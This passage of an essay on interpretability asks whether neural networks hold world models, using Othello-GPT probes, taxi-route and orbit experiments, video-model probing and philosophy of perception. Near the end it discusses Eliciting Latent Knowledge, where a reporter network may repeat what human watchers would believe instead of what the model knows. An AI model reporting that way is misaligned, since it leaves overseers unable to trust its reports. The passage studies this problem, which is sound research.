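| States correspond to the world | Yes, for the properties the probe targets | Indirectly, if edits have the expected effects | Indirectly, if the network treats equal situations alike |
| States change with the world | Yes, if researchers apply it before and after an event | Yes, if the network runs on after the edit | Indirectly, from longer predictions |
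| The network uses them | No | Yes, for the outputs measured | No, since other states could produce the same outputs |

### Othello and the color of the discs

Much of the modern discussion started with *Emergent World Representations*, in which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language-model-style network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal Othello moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a player who traps a row of the opponent's discs turns them over. The network received each game only as a list of squares and had to predict the next one. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time. Memorizing games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 percent when the researchers picked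 one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to detect whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes misclassified at least 20 percent of the squares, not much better than the roughly 27 percent for an untrained network. A small nonlinear probe reduced the error to 1.7 percent. They concluded that the network represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear way.

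Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, rather than by whether it was black or white. With the new labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6 percent of the squares correctly, compared with about 75 percent for black and white.

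A little arithmetic explains the difference. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *p* be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. With 1 for black and −1 for white, the disc's color is

*c* = *m* × *p*

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a model's activations and can't multiply two of them together. A direction that stands for "mine" marks black discs on Black's turns and white discs on White's turns, so over a whole game it carries almost no information about color. On average, about half of the squares are filled, so a probe that recognized empty squares and guessed the color of the rest would score about 75 percent, as the linear probe for black and white did.

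Li and colleagues measured correctly, but they looked for the categories a spectator would use. The network predicts moves for both sides in turn under the same rules, so "mine" and "theirs" suit its task better. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

Both groups also tested whether the network uses its representation of the board. Li and colleagues changed the activations until their probe gave a different color for one square, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result, 0.10 errors, just by adding the vector for "mine" or "theirs" to the activations.

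The network doesn't rely only on the board, however. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board, perhaps because it uses a shortcut when few empty squares remain. Edits to the board still changed its moves late in the game, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that several mechanisms work side by side. They also point out that the network can't be updating its previous board after each move, because that would take one layer per move and it has only eight layers. Instead, it works out the board afresh from the list of moves. The decoded board still changes correctly during the game, so a network can meet the condition about change without any process that resembles the change in the world.

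### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

A network can predict well with a very poor world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a simplified version of Connect 4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. A program that picks a column at random, without keeping track of the board, makes a legal move whenever no column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, this is the case in more than 99 percent of all positions. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network whose allowed next moves are *exactly* right in every situation must have recovered the rules and states of the game, but the example shows that a network can be right almost always without having come close to recovering them.

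Their main experiment used taxi routes in Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections. They trained networks on lists of directions, each starting with an origin and a destination. Some networks learned from shortest routes, others from shortest routes with varied street lengths to imitate traffic, and others from random walks. The same turns are possible from an intersection however the taxi got there, so a network with a good map should treat two routes to it alike. To test this, the researchers took pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection, with the same destination still to reach, and checked whether the network allowed the same continuations after both. They also forced the networks to take detours.

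| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Same continuations from the same place | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 8% |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | Nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 percent of the time without detours, but it nearly always failed when it faced detours at one turn in ten. Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from the random-walk network's directions, and it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. When they added random errors at the same rate to directions from the real map, the resulting map stayed much closer to Manhattan, so a few random errors can't explain the strange streets.

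A probe can find the right intersection 91 percent of the time in a network that treats the same intersection differently depending on the route. This is possible because two activations for the same intersection can both yield the right label and still differ in ways that change what the network predicts next. The probe establishes correspondence under the researchers' reading *r*, but the network's predictions may depend on distinctions that *r* discards.

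Othello-GPT did fairly well on these tests. The version trained on random games treated move sequences alike when they led to the same board, and it coped with forced moves. A version trained on championship games failed immediately when forced off its preferred moves, although the two versions had scored about equally on ordinary tests.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a network learns next instead of what it does now. If a network already has the right world model, a little new training on a related task should lead it to a solution that fits that model. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. According to Newton, that force is

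*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The network's forces were poor, and the formula that best fitted them was nonsense. For one sample of solar systems, it was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. Other samples gave other formulas.

The same study took networks that had learned Othello and trained them further to output the board. The boards they produced were often wrong, but frequently had the same legal moves as the real ones. These networks seem to distinguish boards mainly to the extent needed to predict moves. Probe scores for single squares can hide how often the whole board is wrong. If errors were independent, a probe that is right about 99.6 percent of squares would get all 64 right only 77 percent of the time.

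*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure with orbits to the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting vector, so the vectors for neighboring positions were initially unrelated. Even after training, the best linear probe could recover position from these vectors only roughly, and a network can't calculate a force from distances it represents badly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to make the network robust to its own small errors. When this network could attend to a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the whole orbit, as Kepler did. Restricting its attention to the immediate past led it to represent forces instead, as Newton did.

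The network that fits ellipses would fail a test for force, yet it has states that correspond to the orbit and uses them to predict. Whether a network passes therefore depends on which world model the researchers test for. Vafa and colleagues call theirs a *postulated* world model, and a failure shows only that the network lacks that one. The networks trained on taxi routes are a clearer case of incoherence, because no consistent street map fits their directions.

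### What models learn from video

Moves and coordinates reach a network as symbols. V-JEPA 2, a family of models from Meta, is more relevant to the question about vision because its encoder learns from video without captions. During training, it predicts its own representations of hidden or future patches rather than pixels or words. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes on every layer of this encoder and a second video encoder, VideoMAE-v2, using videos of a simulated rolling ball.

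Speed and the size of the acceleration were decodable from the earliest layers, but the direction of motion became decodable only about a third of the way through the model. At the same depth, probes began to distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing or a cube turning into a cone, and their accuracy rose from about 50 percent to between 85 and 95 percent. The two kinds of probe relied on nearly perpendicular directions in activation space, so the model seems to represent motion separately for tracking direction and for detecting impossible events. Joseph and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't work like a physics engine, which would use one velocity variable for every calculation.

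They also tried to change the decoded direction of motion. Editing along a single probe's direction left the decoded motion more than 80 degrees off target, while editing along all the dozens of directions their probes had found brought the error below half a degree. But they measured success by the direction decoded afterwards, not by what V-JEPA 2 predicted would happen to the ball, so the edits may have changed what the probes detect without changing anything the model does.

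In exploratory work on small networks trained on simulated fluid flow, Modgil (2026, *Readable Is Not Steerable*) found a direction that gave an almost perfect reading of how the flow's energy was divided between large and small swirls. Pushing the activations along that direction did not change the flow that the network produced. Even an untrained network had a direction that tracked the flow's energy, with a correlation of 0.948, because energy is a simple function of the input velocities. A network trained on invented, unphysical motion also allowed better readings of several fluid quantities than one trained on real fluid dynamics. Good decoding therefore doesn't show that a network has learned the physics. These networks were tiny compared with V-JEPA 2, and Modgil doesn't claim that the results carry over to larger models.

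Training on video seems to help most with properties that depend on the order of events. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) compares linear probes on several frozen encoders. V-JEPA scored 80.8 on telling whether a clip runs forwards or backwards, compared with 65.3 for SigLIP, which was trained on captioned images. Their scores on the direction of motion were nearly equal, at 98.8 and 97.4. ViCLIP, which was trained on videos with text, scored only 56.9 on the forwards-or-backwards test, so training on video isn't enough if the training objective doesn't reward attention to what comes next.

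Some video models can't represent velocity at all. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen in a Frame*, studied LeWM, a model that computes a vector for each frame and learns to predict the next frame's vector. Suppose that *q* is the arrangement of things in the scene and that the picture depends only on *q*, without any motion blur. The frame's vector is then

**z** = *E*(*g*(*q*))

where *g* draws the picture and *E* encodes it. Velocity doesn't appear in this formula, so two scenes with the same arrangement and opposite velocities have the same vector, however good the encoder is. Probes on the released models confirmed this. They recovered position very well, with an *R*² of 0.94 to 0.98 (1 would be perfect), but did no better than chance on velocity. Even vectors from three successive frames didn't help a linear probe, perhaps because small errors in each position swamp the tiny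 differences between frames. When Zhang and colleagues added a separate code for motion, their own models became much better at stopping a moving object at a target. The final distance from the target fell by 55 percent for a pendulum and by 64 percent for a pole balanced on a cart.

Researchers can also check decoded quantities against one another. *Time-JEPA* (2026), which adds physical measurements to training on video, does this for driving scenes. It uses the velocity and turning rate decoded by separate probes to calculate where the car should end up. In unfamiliar conditions, the calculated position was off by an average of 1.86 meters, compared with 4.15 for a control model trained further on video alone. Because the researchers apply the laws of motion themselves, this result is evidence that the decoded quantities are consistent with one another but doesn't show that the network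 connects them.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a version of its model that takes a single starting frame and a robot's sequence of actions and predicts how the scene will change. A separate decoder turns the predictions into pictures. When the robot's gripper was closed around a cup, the predicted cup moved with the arm, though it was slightly too low by the last frame. The researchers also gave the model the same actions with the gripper open to see how the predictions would differ. These tests examine the model's behavior but don't identify the internal state responsible for it.

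Joseph and colleagues edited a physical quantity in V-JEPA 2, but predictions were measured only in the robot experiments, where no quantity was edited. The missing experiment is to edit the represented direction of a ball, run the predictor, and check whether the ball ends up where the edit would put it.

### A cup on a tilted tray

Suppose that a waiter carries a tray with a single cup on it, and the tray begins to tilt. The cup stays put as long as

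tan θ ≤ μ

where θ is the tilt and μ measures the friction between cup and tray. With μ = 0.4, the cup holds at 20 degrees and slides at 23. The phrase "about to slide" thus describes the small amount of tilt that remains before the cup moves, and a photograph doesn't show this directly. It shows the tilt, but only hints at the friction, for instance through a wet shine on the tray. A photograph also can't show whether the cup is still at rest or has just begun to slide, as the argument of Zhang and colleagues implies.

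A follower of Sellars would expect a model's early states to form a map of the scene, showing where the cup, the tray and the edge are. Given video, the map would change as the tray tilts, but nothing on it would amount to the claim that the cup will fall. To find that claim, one would look for a later state that leads to advice such as "steady the tray" and that disappears when the model is told the cup is glued down.

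On McDowell's 1994 view, a woman watching the waiter could see *that the cup is slipping*. On his 2008 view, her experience presents the cup's shape, place and movement together, and she judges that it is slipping because she can recognize slipping by sight. A model's counterpart to this experience would bind the tilt to the tray, rather than to a crooked picture on the wall behind it, in a form that later layers could combine with other information. McDowell would probably say that such machinery has content only in an as-if sense.

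According to Evans and his followers, she sees a definite slant and a definite distance to the edge, though not in degrees or centimeters. Peacocke's scenario content includes both, but not whether the cup is about to slide, because the surfaces around her are arranged the same way whether or not the cup is glued down. Her hand may start towards the cup before she has thought anything, and Hanna would count what guides it as a reason. A model that fits this view would have finely graded states for tilt that affect its predictions, though it might report only that the tray is "tilted".

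If a model's early visual representations already use categories close to those of language, words should capture much of what matters in them. If they are more like a map, an outsider will learn more by studying how they are arranged than by describing them in words.

### Words and structure

Attaching words to features would probably yield "cup", "tray" and perhaps "tilted". These labels would help someone check whether the model represents the cup at all, but they would omit the exact tilt and the friction, as word-based lenses generally leave out fine detail. The method also works badly for anything spread over many features. In V-JEPA 2, direction of motion takes up dozens of dimensions, so there may be no single feature to label "sliding left". V-JEPA 2's encoder learned no words, so a connector would have to link its features to words, which raises the same doubt as with DINOv2 about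 where the categories come from.

Labels can also suggest too much, because readers may infer everything that a word implies in English, whether or not the feature has similar effects in the network. Suppose a feature labelled "falling" responds strongly to the tilted tray. The feature might respond to anything that appears in pictures with captions about falling, such as broken cups on a floor, and have no influence on what the model predicts for this picture. A reader would still naturally take the label to mean that the model predicts a fall.

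The alternative is to match structure without using words. Researchers could film many cups on many trays and measure the distance between the model's internal states for every pair of clips. They would then check which physical quantity best explains these distances. Two candidates are the angle and the margin that remains before the cup slides, which can be written as μ − tan θ:

| Scene | Friction μ | Angle θ | Margin μ − tan θ |
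|---|---|---|---|
| Dry tray, slight tilt | 0.4 | 10° | 0.22 |
| Dry tray, strong tilt | 0.4 | 20° | 0.04 |
| Wet tray, slight tilt | 0.2 | 10° | 0.02 |

If the model sorts scenes by angle, its states for the two slightly tilted trays will be close together, but if it sorts them by margin, its state for the wet tray will be close to its state for the strongly tilted dry one. In the second case, a probe for angle would do badly, much as the linear probes for black and white did in Othello. A researcher who tried only that probe might conclude that the model did not represent the tray's condition, whereas matching structure can reveal a category that nobody had thought to look for.

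As with Churchland's maps, though, structure alone doesn't reveal what the states are about. A line of states running from "level" to "steep" could also stand for the height of the tray's lower edge in the picture, or for how long the clip has been running. Filming from different positions and starting the clips at different moments would separate these possibilities, but researchers can only test for alternatives they have thought of. Researchers using this method can also credit a model with too much. The tilt of a tray is fairly easy to extract from pixels, so an untrained network might produce a similar line, as Modgil's untrained network did for energy. The taxi experiments also show that a network's state can match the world without the network's predictions depending on it.

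To find out whether the model uses the margin, researchers would have to change it. They could shift the model's internal state for the dry, slightly tilted tray towards the state for the wet one, let the model predict the next second, and see whether the cup slides.

### The reader's own version of the Given

A researcher needs concepts of her own to know what an activation means. Talk of "reading" activations suggests instead that their meaning is there for anyone who looks, which would be a counterpart of the Given on the researcher's side. Sellars never discussed such a case, but his argument against the Given also applies here, because a vector of 1,024 numbers, like a sensation, does not come already sorted into kinds.

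Careless wording makes the assumption easy to miss. The blog post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that interpretability researchers use "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a direction in activation space, and for something in the world, such as a dog's snout. Philosophers call the first the *vehicle* of a representation and the second its *content*. Someone who uses one word for both may find a direction that responds to pictures of falling cups and conclude that it is the network's representation of falling, when they have identified only a vehicle and not yet its content.

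Correlation doesn't settle that question, because a vehicle correlates with many things at once. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and a small piece of texture. To decide which of these the cell represents, a scientist has to ask what the rest of the brain does with the signal.

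When a researcher's probe outputs "tilted", she needs evidence that the probe is reliable and some understanding of when it is. Sellars required the same of someone who reports that a leaf is green. Her reading is an observation supported by a good deal of other knowledge. If she trained the probe on well-lit laboratory videos, for example, she has little reason to trust it on video from a dim restaurant.

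Researchers can find concepts in a network other than the ones they started with, as the history of Othello-GPT shows. The categories "black" and "white" fitted badly, researchers could measure the bad fit, and other categories fitted better. A researcher can revise any of her readings in light of the others, as long as she doesn't revise them all at once. But she can't check them against an activation whose meaning she knows without interpreting it.

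### Translating between a model's categories and ours

In the Othello and taxi experiments, researchers knew the true state of the world and could check their readings against it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu considered the harder case in which people don't know it. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief might tamper with a camera so that it still shows the diamond after the theft. The system's internal states may reflect the theft, even though nobody watching the video could tell. Engineers could use cases in which people know the answer to train a second network, the *reporter*, to answer questions based on those internal states.

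Two very different reporters would do equally well in training. One translates the system's states into human terms, while the other predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that. Their answers differ only when that person would be mistaken, which is a problem because the engineers wanted a reporter for those cases.

The same can happen with the tray. Suppose someone has stuck the cup down with chewing gum. People who watch the clip say the cup is about to slide, but the model predicts that it will stay in place, perhaps because the model detected that the cup didn't tremble when the tray moved. A reporter that translates the model's states would answer that the cup is secure, while one that imitates people would answer that it is about to slide. Here the engineers can wait and see whether the cup slides. When no later observation will show which answer is right,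 they need another way to choose between the reporters.

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method for finding truth in a language model's activations without using human answers. It searches for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one, as their probabilities of being true should. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues replied in 2023 that arbitrary features can satisfy this requirement, and found cases in which the method picked out some other prominent feature of the text. A direction that meets the requirement therefore doesn't necessarily represent truth.

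A stricter standard for translation comes from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They ask when a detailed system, such as a network, carries out a simpler computation that people can understand. Their answer requires a translation τ from states of the network to states of the simpler model, and a matching translation ω for interventions, such that

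τ(outcome of the network after intervention *i*) = outcome of the simpler model after intervention ω(*i*)

This has to hold for a range of interventions, so the translation must get right both what happens and what would happen if things were different. A reading of the tray that meets this standard would give the right prediction for a wetter tray as well as the actual one.

But more than one translation can meet the standard. Geiger and colleagues give an example with a simple circuit, which we can picture as four switches and a lamp. Let *B*₁ be 1 if the first two switches match and 0 if they don't, and let *B*₂ be the same for the last two. The lamp is on if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal. A second description keeps *B*₁, renamed *D*₁, and replaces *B*₂ with *D*₂, which is 1 if *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal and 0 if they aren't. The lamp is then on if *D*₂ is 1. Each description can be calculated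 from the other, so they carry the same information.

The two descriptions differ in what counts as changing one thing. Changing *B*₁ alone switches the lamp, but changing *D*₁ alone does not, because *D*₂ stays fixed, which in the other description means that both *B*₁ and *B*₂ have changed. The tray has the same ambiguity. Increasing the angle makes the cup slide if the friction is held fixed, but not if the margin is held fixed, because the friction then has to rise with the angle. To "change only the tilt" inside a model, researchers must first decide which other quantities to hold fixed, and the activations don't determine that choice.

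Geiger and colleagues recommend judging translations by how well they help to predict and generalize to new cases. This standard favors "mine" and "theirs" over "black" and "white" in Othello, because "mine" and "theirs" lead to simpler edits that work at least as well. The standard gives less guidance when two translations predict equally well. Nanda and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined network that calculates gravity and has a neuron for the square of the distance between two objects. One could equally call this a nonlinear representation of distance or, since Newton's law uses the square, a linear representation of the more natural quantity.

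Some of a model's categories may have no human equivalent. Researchers could try to learn such a category by studying clips that the model groups together until they could sort new clips the same way, and then give it a name. By Brandom's standard, the name would at first be only a label, like "grivey", the word for whatever lights up the wand. To turn it into a concept, they would have to find out what follows from belonging to the category, for instance whether cups in that group slide, tip over or stay where they are when the waiter stops.
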